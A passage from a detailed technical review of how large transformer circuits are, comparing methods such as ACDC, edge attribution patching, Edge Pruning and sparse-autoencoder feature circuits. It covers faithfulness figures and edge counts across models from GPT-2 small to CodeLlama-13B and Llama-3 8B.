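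The circuit is also incomplete. When the researchers removed the 40 heads that fetch the object, the full model was still right 19% of the time, while the circuit was never right. Without the group of seven, the full model was right 23% of the time and the circuit 2%. Other heads in the model must be able to do some of the same work, possibly as backups like those in the IOI circuit.

The paper's main purpose was to compare Llama-7B with versions of it that had been fine-tuned, or trained further. Two of these, Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, learned arithmetic and also became better at tracking boxes, reaching 82% accuracy. The 72 nodes from Llama-7B reached 73% and 72% accuracy in the two models. When Prakash and colleagues searched for circuits in these models directly, they found one of 175 nodes in each and concluded that fine-tuning had added components.

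The difference between 72 and 175 is weak evidence for this, because the search started with 90 nodes for Llama-7B and 200 for the fine-tuned models. The Llama-7B circuit could never have reached 175. Pruning removed none of the five nodes in its first group, which suggests that a larger starting group might have kept more. The 175 nodes found in Goat-7B also work in the original Llama-7B, where they reach 77% accuracy, well above both the 72-node circuit and the full model, so the extra nodes may have been useful before any fine-tuning.

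### Comparing the four counts

The circuits contain 7% of all components of the kinds counted in GPT-2 small (12% for the longer version), 25% in the docstring model, 0.9% in Chinchilla and 6.5% in Llama-7B. The Chinchilla figure is so low mainly because it covers only the last step, and the Llama-7B figure excludes the MLP layers, so these percentages are not good evidence that larger models use a smaller share of their components for a task.

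| Task and model | Nodes counted | Taken from | Performance recovered | Left out of the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than, GPT-2 small | 7 heads and 4 MLP layers; 10 and 8 when traced back to the tokens | 144 heads and 12 MLP layers | Probability difference of 72.7% (71.5% for the longer version); full model 81.7% | The inputs to the 7 heads; in the longer version, only what forms their queries |
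| Docstrings, four-layer model | 8 heads | 32 heads; the model has no MLP layers | Accuracy of 42%; full model 56% | Three further heads that raise accuracy to 58% |
| Multiple choice, Chinchilla 70B | 32 heads and 13 MLP layers, at the last position | 5,120 heads and 80 MLP layers | Most of the accuracy, using outputs from a run of the whole model | Nearly all steps before the output |
| Entity tracking, Llama-7B | 72 heads at a position (67 distinct heads) | 1,024 heads at each position | Accuracy of 66%; full model 66% | All 32 MLP layers, and the inputs to the first group of heads |

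## Circuits found by scoring and removing edges in GPT-2 small

To trace a circuit by hand, a researcher must decide at every step which components matter enough to follow. In 2023 researchers began to automate this search. Some methods remove edges one at a time and check how much the output changes, so the size of the circuit depends on how much change the researcher allows. Others estimate the importance of every edge at once and keep the highest-scoring ones, and the researcher usually chooses the size in advance.

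### Removing edges one at a time

Conmy and colleagues call their method ACDC, short for Automatic Circuit DisCovery. It needs prompts that show the behaviour, matching prompts that don't, and a threshold τ. It works as follows:

1. Start with the full graph as the circuit, and store the value of every edge on the changed prompts.
2. Go to the output node and pick one of the edges that enter it. Replace that edge's value with the stored one and run the model.
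3. Leave the edge out permanently if KL(M, C without the edge) − KL(M, C) < τ, where M is the full model and C is the circuit as it stands. Otherwise put the edge back.
4. Test the other edges into the same node, then move to the node before it, and continue back to the input.

Working backwards saves effort because once a node has lost all its outgoing edges, the edges that enter it no longer affect the output, so they fail the test too.

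The threshold τ limits the damage from each edge removal but not the total. In one run on the four-layer docstring model, τ was 0.005 and the finished circuit had a KL divergence of 0.33, which is 66 times as large, because ACDC had removed over 1,100 edges and the small losses added up. We therefore can't infer a circuit's faithfulness from τ.

### The 68-edge and nine-head circuits

On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges, or 0.2%. All 68 are among the 262 edges of the circuit found by hand, and they include all five of that circuit's component types. For this run, Conmy and colleagues used the probability difference between later and earlier years instead of KL divergence, with τ set to 0.01585 and 100 prompts.

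The 68 edges ACDC found are 26% of the 262 edges in the hand-found circuit. The 262-edge circuit has a probability difference of 72% and a KL divergence of 0.078. The model's probability difference on the same kind of prompts is 84%. Conmy and colleagues do not list these scores for the 68-edge circuit, so it is unclear whether the other 194 edges are unnecessary or ACDC missed them.

This threshold also seems to have been favourable. The researchers used the area under the ROC curve to compare ACDC with the hand-found circuits across many thresholds. This score is 1 if a method separates the hand-found edges perfectly from the rest, and about 0.5 if it picks edges at random. On greater-than, ACDC scored 0.46 with the probability difference and 0.85 with KL divergence.

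The best-known IOI run used KL divergence and a τ of 0.0575, on a coarser graph in which each head has a single input. It took eight minutes on one GPU. The resulting circuit has nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues found by hand, and Conmy and colleagues say that these nine are sufficient for the task. The nine heads belong to three classes, which Conmy and colleagues list in one passage as name mover, S-inhibition and previous token heads, but in another passage they say that the circuit has no previous token heads.

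With τ at 0.00398, about 14 times lower, ACDC kept 443 of 32,923 edges. This circuit includes previous token heads and both negative name movers, but also many heads that are not among the 26 identified by hand, such as 9.2 and 11.11. The circuit found at the higher threshold misses 17 of the 26. The graph was also finer in the lower-threshold run, so the threshold may not explain the whole difference between the circuits. Without an independent check, we can't say whether the extra heads are errors or parts that Wang and colleagues overlooked.

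### Docstring circuits at different thresholds

Conmy and colleagues give the most complete set of sizes for the docstring task, where the full graph has only 1,377 edges.

| Circuit | Edges | KL divergence | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Eight hand-found heads with all their connections | 464 | 0.83 | −0.62 |
| ACDC using KL divergence, τ = 0.005 | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
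| ACDC using logit difference, τ = 0.067 | 98 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Hand-found circuit with only the described connections | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |
| ACDC using KL divergence, τ = 0.095 | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |

The 34-edge circuit closely matches the 37-edge one in size and heads, which is good evidence that ACDC can reproduce what people found. But both circuits score a wrong name above the right one on average. The smallest circuit in the table that scores the right name higher has 98 edges. It also does better than the 464-edge circuit on both measures, so a larger circuit isn't necessarily more faithful if its edges are poorly chosen.

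The kind of ablation also changes the number of edges. With zero ablation at the same threshold as the 98-edge run, ACDC kept 177 edges, and the KL divergence rose to 3.35.

### What ACDC tends to miss

ACDC has trouble finding components that work against the right answer. When it optimised the logit difference, removing a negative name mover head counted as an improvement, and ACDC did not find these heads at any threshold. Some IOI circuits found this way had logit differences above 15, compared with about 4 for the model itself. Conmy and colleagues prefer KL divergence partly because it penalises such overshooting, but even with KL divergence, ACDC found the negative heads only at very low thresholds.

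ACDC also misses backups. Conmy and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer in which two heads feed an MLP layer that computes "or", so either head is enough to produce the output. ACDC removes the edge from the first head it tests, because this doesn't change the output, and then has to keep the edge from the second. The resulting circuit is faithful but incomplete, and the order of testing determines which head it includes. The backup name movers in the IOI circuit are a similar case, though real heads are rarely exact duplicates.

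### Scoring every edge at once

ACDC has to run the model again for every edge it tests. Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids this by estimating what each test would show. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, computed the estimates for all edges from two forward passes, which are ordinary runs of the model, and one backward pass, which calculates gradients. For an edge from node u to node v, the estimate is

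score(u→v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥL.

Here zᵤ is the output of u on the original prompt, and z′ᵤ is its output on the changed prompt. L is a loss, such as the negative logit difference, and ∇ᵥL is its gradient, the rate at which L changes with the input to v. For example, if the changed prompt moves u's output by 2 units in some direction, and the loss rises by 0.3 per unit in that direction, the score is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6.

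Two forward passes give the outputs on the original and changed prompts, and a backward pass gives the gradients at every node. Syed and colleagues averaged the scores over many pairs of prompts, ranked the edges by absolute score and kept the top k. The researcher chooses k, so the number of edges kept does not reflect the task.

EAP's estimates are rough. On the docstring task, they accounted for only 27% of the variation in the effects measured by patching each edge, and they were about twice as large as those effects. Even so, EAP agreed with the hand-found circuits better than ACDC did on two of the three tasks that Syed and colleagues tried. For docstrings, they improved the agreement by running ACDC on the edges that EAP had kept.

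EAP cannot use KL divergence as its loss. On the original prompt, the unchanged model matches itself exactly, so the divergence is at its minimum of zero. The gradient there is also zero, so every edge would score zero.

### EAP with integrated gradients

A gradient is reliable only for small changes. If the loss is flat near the original value but rises steeply further away, EAP gives the edge a score near zero although replacing its value would do real damage. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, addressed this with a variant called EAP-IG, where IG stands for integrated gradients. It averages the gradient over several blends of the two prompts:

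score(u→v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σ ∇ᵥL(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), summed over k = 1 to m.

Here x and x′ are the token embeddings of the original and changed prompts, and m is the number of blends. With m = 1, the formula gives ordinary EAP. Hanna and colleagues used m = 5, which takes about five times as long but is still far quicker than patching every edge. The blended prompts also make KL divergence usable, because the model's output on them differs from its output on the original prompt.

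They also changed the method for picking edges from the scores. The highest-scoring edges may not connect to one another, and an edge from a node that receives no information from the prompt is useless. Their greedy procedure starts at the logits and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge that leads into a node already in the circuit. It then removes any node that isn't connected to the input.

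This clean-up can make a circuit smaller than the size requested. On subject-verb agreement, Hanna and colleagues requested 1,000 edges and got 807 with EAP and 916 with EAP-IG. When they requested 100 or 200 edges with EAP, none were left after the clean-up, because EAP had given too low a score to a necessary edge, the one from the embedding to the first MLP layer.

Their graph of GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, 432 fewer than the 32,923 of Conmy and colleagues. The difference is exactly three per attention head, probably because Conmy and colleagues also count the links from a head's query, key and value inputs to the head itself. This has a negligible effect on the percentages.

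Hanna and colleagues aimed for circuits with 1–2% of the edges, or about 325 to 650, and a faithfulness of at least 85%. A variant of greater-than about price ranges needed only 300 edges, and one about rising lists of years needed 200. IOI was harder. Measured by logit difference, the circuits found by EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits based on the measured effect of each edge quickly passed 0.8.

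### A circuit can have the right heads and still fail

Conmy et al. and Syed et al. judged their methods mainly by how well the resulting circuits agreed with hand-found ones. Hanna et al. showed that such agreement can be misleading. The smallest EAP circuit containing at least 90% of the hand-found IOI nodes had a faithfulness of 0%, and the equivalent circuit for greater-than had a faithfulness of 51%. A circuit can include nearly all the right heads and still be unfaithful because it lacks an edge they depend on.

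If every edge in a circuit is also in the hand-found one, as with the 68 edges for greater-than, the method has found nothing new. It may still have left out parts that the model uses, which would make the circuit look simpler than the mechanism is.

*Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025) compared IOI circuits with about 94% of the edges removed, which would leave roughly 1,900 edges of a 32,000-edge graph. Even at this size, the EAP circuit lacked some of the S-inhibition heads, because these work together with other heads and score low individually.

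Gu and colleagues avoided this by using EAP only for a first, generous selection of edges, then applying Edge Pruning, a slower method that learns which edges to keep. The resulting circuit retained all four S-inhibition heads and had a logit difference of 3.42, compared with 3.13 for EAP and 3.48 for Edge Pruning alone. EAP took 4 seconds, the combination 26 minutes and Edge Pruning 49 minutes.

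### Edge counts on the same tasks in 2026

Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, ran ACDC and EAP-IG on ten tasks in GPT-2 small using the same graph and the same measure of faithfulness, which makes the counts much easier to compare. The measure is

f = 1 − KL / KL₀,

where KL is the circuit's divergence from the full model and KL₀ is the divergence with every edge removed. The target was an f of at least 0.9.

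Khadka also tested a new method that uses reinforcement learning to train a system to remove edges. The system starts with the 3,000 edges with the highest EAP-IG scores and removes edges from this set in batches. It receives a reward for removing edges and a penalty if faithfulness falls below a target. Khadka trained one system on variants of IOI, greater-than and docstrings, then briefly trained it further on each of the other seven tasks before using it on that task.

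The table gives the number of edges, with f in brackets. The EAP-IG column uses scores based on the logit difference or a similar task measure where one exists.

| Task | ACDC | EAP-IG | Learned method |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 211 (0.90) | 1,000 (0.91) | 1,123 (0.96) |
| Greater-than | 84 (0.94) | 100 (0.93) | 464 (0.98) |
| Docstrings | 502 (0.94) | 2,000 (0.90) | 725 (0.89) |
| Gendered pronouns | 67 (0.94) | 100 (0.98) | 390 (0.99) |
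| Subject-verb agreement | 163 (0.91) | 700 (0.92) | 440 (0.94) |
| Acronyms | 103 (0.94) | 100 (0.91) | 445 (0.96) |
| Simple syllogisms | 108 (0.93) | 3,000 (just under 0.9) | 290 (0.92) |
| Syllogisms with opposites | 155 (0.92) | 2,000 (0.90) | 700 (0.94) |
| Capitals of countries | 113 (0.72) | 3,000 (0.89) | 650 (0.89) |
| Multiple choice | 217 (0.94) | 2,000 (0.91) | 700 (0.93) |

On eight of the ten tasks, ACDC found the smallest circuit that met the target. But it was slow, needing 4,383 runs of the model for greater-than and 11,918 for IOI. The learned method used about 2,500 runs per task, but training it took around 600,000 more, and Khadka does not claim an overall saving.

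Among the tasks on which ACDC met the target, the gap between ACDC and EAP-IG is largest for the two kinds of syllogism and for multiple choice. This is likely because EAP-IG scores each edge separately in the intact model, while ACDC tests edges after removing others and so can detect when an edge has become more or less important. Khadka attributes the gap to mechanisms spread over many edges, for which the estimated scores are unreliable. Switching EAP-IG to KL divergence didn't solve the problem and raised the edge count for IOI to 1,500.

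Small differences in the table mean little. Khadka tried only three values of τ for ACDC, and the EAP-IG sizes are round numbers, so 84 and 100 edges for greater-than are practically the same result. The learned method often kept more edges than its target, which may partly explain its higher faithfulness. The docstring row is also for GPT-2 small, so its 502 edges are not comparable with the 34 to 258 that ACDC kept in the four-layer model.

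For greater-than, a circuit of 84 edges had a faithfulness of 0.94, so it seems plausible that the 68 edges in the older ACDC result were nearly sufficient, although the prompts and measures differed. For IOI, the same algorithm and model gave 443 edges in the older result and 211 in the newer one. The 443 came from one low threshold, chosen to show that the negative heads could appear, while 211 is the size of the smallest circuit that met a target.

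Edge counts also treat each MLP layer as one node. In *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) instead decided separately whether to keep each layer, head and neuron. They counted nodes because there are too many edges to manage at this level of detail, with 2.3 million between the first two MLP layers of GPT-2 alone. They found that IOI requires all the MLP layers, none of which are in the list of 26 heads, and that removing most MLP layers does little harm to performance on greater-than.

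The greater-than finding is surprising, because the hand-found circuit relies on four MLP layers to compare the years. The scoring may partly explain the result. Haider and colleagues ignore years within ten of the start year, so a circuit can score well with only a rough comparison.

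## Edge Pruning in a 13-billion-parameter model

ACDC and EAP both have drawbacks in larger models. ACDC tests edges one by one, and CodeLlama-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model that Meta trained to write code, has 3,872,820 edges when its graph separates queries, keys and values. EAP is much faster, but it scores each edge as if all the others were still in place. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) instead used gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, to choose all the edges together.

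### How Edge Pruning works

The model's own weights stay fixed. Training adjusts only a set of masks, one for each edge, with values between 0 and 1. A mask of 1 keeps the edge, and a mask of 0 removes it by interchange ablation. A mask of 0.7 gives a blend of 70% of the edge's normal value and 30% of its value on the changed prompt. The output of component i is then

yᵢ = fᵢ( z₀ᵢ·y₀ + (1 − z₀ᵢ)·ỹ₀ + Σ [ zⱼᵢ·yⱼ + (1 − zⱼᵢ)·ỹⱼ ] ), summed over all earlier components j,

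where fᵢ is the component's computation, y₀ is the token embedding, yⱼ is the output of component j, a tilde marks values from the changed prompt, and zⱼᵢ is the mask on the edge from j to i.

Each component now receives its own blend, so the components can no longer share one running sum. The program has to store the earlier outputs separately and add them up again for each component, which takes a lot of memory.

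Training minimises the KL divergence between the circuit and the full model, plus a penalty for missing a target sparsity:

penalty = λ₁·(t − s) + λ₂·(t − s)².

Here s is the current sparsity, t is the target, and the weights λ₁ and λ₂ adjust during training to keep pushing s toward t. The target starts at 0 and rises steadily for most of the run. Sparsity usually ends up slightly below the target, so Bhaskar and colleagues set targets as high as 1.1 for GPT-2 small and 1.2 for CodeLlama, although no circuit can leave out more than 100% of the edges. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026), which reran the method on IOI, warns that targets above 1 are not the sparsities reached.

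Training tended to get stuck at low sparsities when only edges had masks. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore also gave each component a mask that multiplies the masks on all its outgoing edges, so that training can remove those edges all at once.

In the last step, the program rounds each mask to 0 or 1. It averages all the masks to determine what share of edges to keep, then searches for the cutoff that rounds exactly that share up to 1. The cutoff was usually between 0.2 and 0.8, but a researcher who wants a circuit of a particular size can choose a different one.

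The size of a circuit found by Edge Pruning depends on the target sparsity and the length of training. The method does not stop at a faithfulness threshold, and the researcher measures faithfulness afterwards.

### Results in GPT-2 small

Bhaskar and colleagues tested their circuits on different prompts from the ones used to find them, whereas earlier researchers had tended to use the same prompts for both. Their main IOI dataset has 30 sentence templates, with 200 examples for finding the circuit and 36,084 for testing it.

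On this dataset, an Edge Pruning circuit with 98.8% sparsity was as faithful as an ACDC circuit with 96.8% sparsity and performed the task equally well. Out of about 32,000 edges in the full graph, the ACDC circuit kept roughly 1,000, which is 2.65 times as many as the roughly 400 in the Edge Pruning circuit.

The researchers also compared the three methods at the same size, a sparsity of about 96.6%, which is around 1,100 edges.

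| Method | KL divergence, 200 examples | Time, 200 examples | KL divergence, 100,000 examples | Time, 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | Too slow to run | Too slow to run |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |

The three circuits in the first column have nearly the same number of edges but differ greatly in quality. Choosing at random between the two names would give a KL divergence of 0.69, so the ACDC and EAP circuits are worse than guessing by this measure. The 2.65-fold saving is also less impressive because an ACDC circuit of about this size is a low standard to match.

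Edge Pruning's advantage was smaller on easier tasks. On IOI with a single template and on gendered pronouns, all three methods did about equally well at low sparsities. The researchers suggest that the approximations in ACDC and EAP are good enough for tasks with only one template or two possible answers.

Bhaskar and colleagues printed diagrams of two very small circuits because their better ones had too many edges to draw. The greater-than circuit has a sparsity of 99.77%, or about 75 edges, and a probability difference of 44%. The hand-found circuit, with 262 edges, reached 72% on somewhat different prompts. The gendered pronoun circuit has about 67 edges and produces the right pronoun only 55% of the time, close to chance. In Khadka's later comparison, ACDC's circuit for the same task also had 67 edges but a faithfulness of 0.94. The contrast probably reflects differences in prompts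 and measures, since Edge Pruning slightly outperformed ACDC on this task at high sparsities in Bhaskar and colleagues' tests.

Edge Pruning also recovered the exact circuits in two tiny transformers built to run known programs. One computes the fraction of "x" characters so far, and the other reverses a list. The researchers had to adjust the training settings for the list-reversing model to get the right amount of pruning.

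### Two circuits in CodeLlama-13B

For the larger model, Bhaskar and colleagues chose a task in which the model reads an expression such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)" and answers True or False. Each expression has three to six True or False values and up to three levels of brackets.

Edge Pruning produced one circuit for each of two kinds of prompt. The instruction prompt tells the model to evaluate an expression, while the few-shot prompt shows three solved examples without an instruction. The instruction circuit has 1,041 edges (0.03% of the total) and the few-shot circuit has 1,464 (0.04%), with 653 edges in common. The researchers tested both circuits, and the shared edges alone, on both prompts.

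| Edges kept | Accuracy, instruction prompt | Accuracy, few-shot prompt | Exact match, instruction prompt | Exact match, few-shot prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,041 (instruction circuit) | 79.25% | 74.50% | 90.00% | 79.00% |
| 1,464 (few-shot circuit) | 75.75% | 87.25% | 84.50% | 91.25% |
| 653 (shared edges) | 72.50% | 68.25% | 79.75% | 72.50% |

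Exact match, the share of prompts on which the circuit gives the same answer as the full model, right or wrong, is a stricter test of faithfulness than accuracy. On its own prompt, the instruction circuit is only 2.75 percentage points less accurate than the model, but the two disagree on 10% of expressions. If both always answer True or False, only the model is right on about 6.4% of expressions, and only the circuit is right on about 3.6%. The accuracies are close partly because these disagreements offset each other.

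We can't convert these figures into the faithfulness scores used for other circuits, because Bhaskar and colleagues list no accuracy for the model with every edge ablated. They also trained each circuit only once, so it is unclear whether the few-shot prompt needs 400 more edges or another run would have given different sizes.

The percentages make the circuits sound smaller than they are because CodeLlama's graph is much larger than GPT-2 small's. The instruction circuit has 1,041 edges, about as many as the IOI circuits in the comparison of the three methods. That is 0.03% of CodeLlama's graph, while about 1,100 edges are 3.4% of GPT-2 small's.

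### Do the two prompts use the same mechanism?

Each circuit does fairly well on the other's prompt, and the shared edges alone perform better than chance. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the same mechanism explains much of the model's behaviour in both cases, but that other components must also matter. The effect of those other components is clearest in the few-shot case, where accuracy drops from 87.25% to 68.25% when only the shared edges remain.

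The 653 shared edges are 62.7% of the smaller circuit. Two random sets of edges of these sizes would share less than one edge on average, but this is a weak baseline because any two working circuits in the same model may share edges for general language processing. A better baseline would be the overlap with a circuit for an unrelated task, but the researchers did not look for one in CodeLlama.

It would also help to know how much two CodeLlama circuits for the same prompt overlap. Bhaskar and colleagues ran the method on GPT-2 small 12 times per task, with different random starting points. The circuits for each task had similar sparsity and faithfulness, but they differed in their edges. The overlap between pairs, measured as shared edges divided by all edges in either circuit, was mostly 0.5 to 0.7, which means that two circuits of equal size would share about 67–82% of their edges. The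 two CodeLlama circuits have an overlap of 0.35 by the same measure. Some of the difference between them could therefore come from random variation between runs rather than from the prompts.

### What remains unexplained

Bhaskar and colleagues examined only a small region of the few-shot circuit. In an expression such as "a and b", head 8.16 attends from "and" to the token before it. Head 10.24 attends from "b" back to "and", where it can read head 8.16's output. Together the two heads may compute the value of the expression.

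The same attention pattern appears when "a" is a longer expression in brackets. The researchers speculate that the model guesses the value of the bracketed part, continues calculating and checks the guess later, but they did not test this. They write that circuits with over 1,000 edges remain difficult to interpret, and that even a perfectly faithful circuit can misrepresent how the full model does a task. Each of the two circuits is a small set of edges that nearly suffices for the task, but most of those edges have no known function.

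Finding the circuits also took a lot of compute. Each CodeLlama run took about 35 hours on 32 H100 GPUs, or 1,120 GPU-hours, compared with about 45 minutes on one GPU for GPT-2 small. To save memory, Haider and colleagues removed whole nodes before pruning edges on IOI. Pruning edges after nodes raised the share of edges removed from 93.4% to 97.1%, needed only 1.3 gigabytes of extra memory and lowered accuracy from 98.4% to 96.1%.

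### Later circuits in models with billions of parameters

Some later work applied Edge Pruning to much smaller models, such as the transformer with 2.42 million parameters in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (Daniels, Davis and colleagues, 2025). Comparisons between methods also tend to use GPT-2, which *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes as the only model that all the earlier methods support.

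In larger models, several teams have ranked edges with EAP-IG instead. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, studied five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B. They described these as the largest models that circuit-finding methods could handle within memory and computing limits, although circuits for the larger CodeLlama model had appeared the year before. For each task, they kept the smallest number of top-ranked edges that gave a faithfulness of at least 85%. Averaged over the models, the circuits' share of edges ranged from 0.71% for subject-verb agreement to 3.00% for a task about the colours of objects.

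Llama-3 8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, or about 1.6 million edges when queries, keys and values are counted separately. The average shares would correspond to roughly 11,000 to 48,000 edges in this model, at least ten times as many as in the instruction circuit of the larger CodeLlama. Edge Pruning may explain part of the gap, because it selects edges that work well together. But the tasks and measures also differ, and a circuit can score well on Boolean expressions just by favouring the right one of two answers. Hanna and colleagues also kept edges that work against the right answer to make the circuits more complete.

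At least half of the edges in each circuit were common to all the tasks, and most of these connected one MLP layer to another. Every circuit included all the MLP layers. When the researchers selected whole nodes instead of edges, the circuits contained about 25% of the model on average, since keeping a node in effect keeps all its outgoing edges.

### Circuits with a fixed share of edges

*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) mainly used the top 2.5% of edges for every task, which is about 40,000 edges in Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows how faithful each of these circuits was on its own task.

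| Task | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic in digits | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Arithmetic in words | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| School maths problems | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Writing an expression in words | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Writing words as an expression | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Finding the first operation to carry out | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Finding the main word of a phrase | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 1.60 | 1.13 |
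| Gendered pronouns | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| Naming a category, such as "flower" for roses | 0.79 | 0.94 |

Keeping the same 2.5% of edges reproduces only about half of the behaviour on some tasks and overshoots on others, so this figure doesn't measure how many edges a task needs. Even the lower scores may overstate how well a circuit captures its task. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit for finding the first operation scores 0.51 on that task, but the circuit for subject-verb agreement also scores 0.40 on it. Kisako and colleagues also tried keeping the smallest set of edges with a faithfulness above 0.85, so that circuit size could vary by task.

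*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) used the top 5% of edges in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, or about 80,000 edges if the graph is the same. The researchers again chose the size in advance.

A widely used benchmark avoids choosing a size at all. *MIB* (2025) provides a standard set of tasks for comparing circuit-finding methods, and its models include Llama-3.1 8B and Gemma-2 2B. As Arora and colleagues explain, one of its two scores is

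CMD = ∫ |1 − faithfulness(Cₖ)| dk, for k from 0 to 1,

where Cₖ is the circuit with a share k of the model's edges. A lower score means that the method's circuits stay closer to the full model across all sizes. This is a fairer way to compare methods than using one arbitrary size, but it doesn't give an edge count for any task.

The choice of method can affect a circuit's size more than the size of the model does. *Query Circuits* (2025) looked for circuits that explain the answer to a single exam question in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. To reach an average score of 0.6 on the paper's measure of faithfulness, plain EAP-IG needed 200,000 edges (51.7% of the graph), while the best new method needed 5,000 (1.3%).

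The share of edges also depends on how the model is built. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that circuits took up 30.9% of edges in Pythia-70m, a model with 70 million parameters, and 2.8% in Pythia-1.4b. But the share was 9.1% in Pythia-1b and only 4.4% in the smaller Pythia-410m, probably because Pythia-410m has several times as many possible edges. It has 24 layers of 16 heads, while Pythia-1b has 16 layers of 8 heads.

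## Circuits made of sparse features or single neurons

In most of the edge counts for GPT-2 small and the larger models, each unit is a whole attention head or MLP layer, which takes part in many unrelated computations. Marks and colleagues argue that this makes circuits hard to interpret, because we can know that a head matters for a task without knowing which of its functions the task uses. Using such large units may also inflate the size of a circuit, as with MLP 10 in the greater-than circuit, where ten neurons can do a rough version of the layer's work.

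Single neurons can be just as confusing as larger units. One neuron that Marks and colleagues looked at seems to respond to the beginnings and ends of sentences, and more strongly to any word in a sentence that contains capital letters or numbers. Many researchers believe that models spread each concept over many neurons, and have turned to learned features instead.

### How a sparse autoencoder produces features

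A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns features from the activations at one place in a model, such as the output of one MLP layer. It first turns the activation x into a long list of feature values, most of them zero. It then adds up the directions that belong to the non-zero features:

x = f₁·v₁ + f₂·v₂ + … + b + ε.

Here vᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ is its activation, b is a constant, and ε is the error, the part of x that the features don't reconstruct. Training minimises the error plus a penalty on the sum of the feature activations, which pushes most of them to zero.

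Marks and colleagues trained 19 SAEs for the six-layer model Pythia-70M. One covers the embeddings, and the others cover the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of each layer. Each activation has 512 dimensions and each SAE has 64 times as many features, which makes 32,768 features per SAE and about 620,000 in total. On average, only about 1,860 features across all 19 SAEs are active per token, so comparing a circuit's size with that number is more informative than comparing it with 620,000.

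The existing SAEs used for the larger Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, have only eight times as many features as the activation has dimensions.

A circuit can contain features and error nodes, with one error node for each SAE at each token position. Together, the features and errors reproduce the model's activations exactly, so a circuit loses faithfulness only through the nodes that researchers ablate.

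### Scoring nodes and edges

The main tests of Marks and colleagues use pairs of prompts that differ in one noun, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". The measure m is the difference between the log probabilities of the two verb forms, such as "has" and "have". Each node v gets a score that estimates how much m would change if v took its value from the other prompt:

score(v) = (v′ − v) · (average of ∇ᵥm over ten blends of v and v′).

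This resembles EAP-IG, but it blends the node's two values instead of the embeddings of the two prompts. A single gradient is faster and accurate for most nodes, but it underestimates the effects of nodes in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream, so the researchers used the slower estimate.

They average each score over the prompts and keep every node whose score is larger than a threshold T_N, whether positive or negative. They then score the edges between these nodes. For an edge from u to v, the estimate is

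score(u→v) = ∇ᵥm · ∇ᵤv · (u′ − u),

where the gradient ∇ᵤv covers only the direct effect of u on v, with all nodes in between held fixed. A second threshold, T_E, decides which edges stay. Raising T_N shrinks the circuit in both nodes and edges, while raising T_E mainly removes edges.

The thresholds vary from circuit to circuit, which partly explains why the circuits differ in size. For Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues used a T_N of 0.1 for two of their four agreement tasks and 0.2 for the other two, with T_E set to a tenth of T_N. T_N was 0.4 for a circuit that continues number sequences.

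If all prompts follow one template, the researchers count a feature separately at each token position. For varied text, they add up its scores over all positions and count it at most once. Suppose T_N is 0.1 and a feature scores 0.06 at one word and 0.07 at another. The feature is in the circuit only if the scores are added together, which gives 0.13.

### Subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B

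The four tasks ask for a verb that agrees with its subject:

- in a simple sentence ("The parents"),
- inside a relative clause ("The athlete that the managers"),
- after a relative clause ("The athlete that the managers like"),
- after a prepositional phrase ("The secretaries near the cars").

Marks and colleagues varied T_N to get circuits of many sizes and measured each circuit's faithfulness on new prompts while mean-ablating everything outside the circuit. For comparison, they built circuits from neurons in the same way. The last row of the table is for a different task, described below.

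| | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Features and error nodes that explain most of the performance | About 100 | About 500 |
| Neurons that explain half of the performance | About 1,500 | About 50,000 |
| Circuit for agreement after a relative clause | 86 nodes, faithfulness 0.21 | 223 nodes, faithfulness 0.21 |
| Circuit for classifying professions | 67 features | 46 features |

By this count, neuron circuits are at least 15 times as large as feature circuits in Pythia-70M and 100 times as large in Gemma-2-2B. Ablating the circuit itself shows a similar difference. Removing a few nodes of a feature circuit destroys the model's performance, but doing the same with neurons requires removing hundreds in Pythia-70M and thousands in Gemma-2-2B.

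The test excludes the first third of each circuit because early components mostly respond to particular words, and the new prompts contain different words from the ones used to find the circuit. A circuit can therefore score well even if its early part is wrong. This may also help explain why 86 nodes reach a faithfulness of only 0.21 when about 100 explain most of the performance. Many of the 86 nodes are in early layers, and the figure of 100 is a rough average over four tasks.

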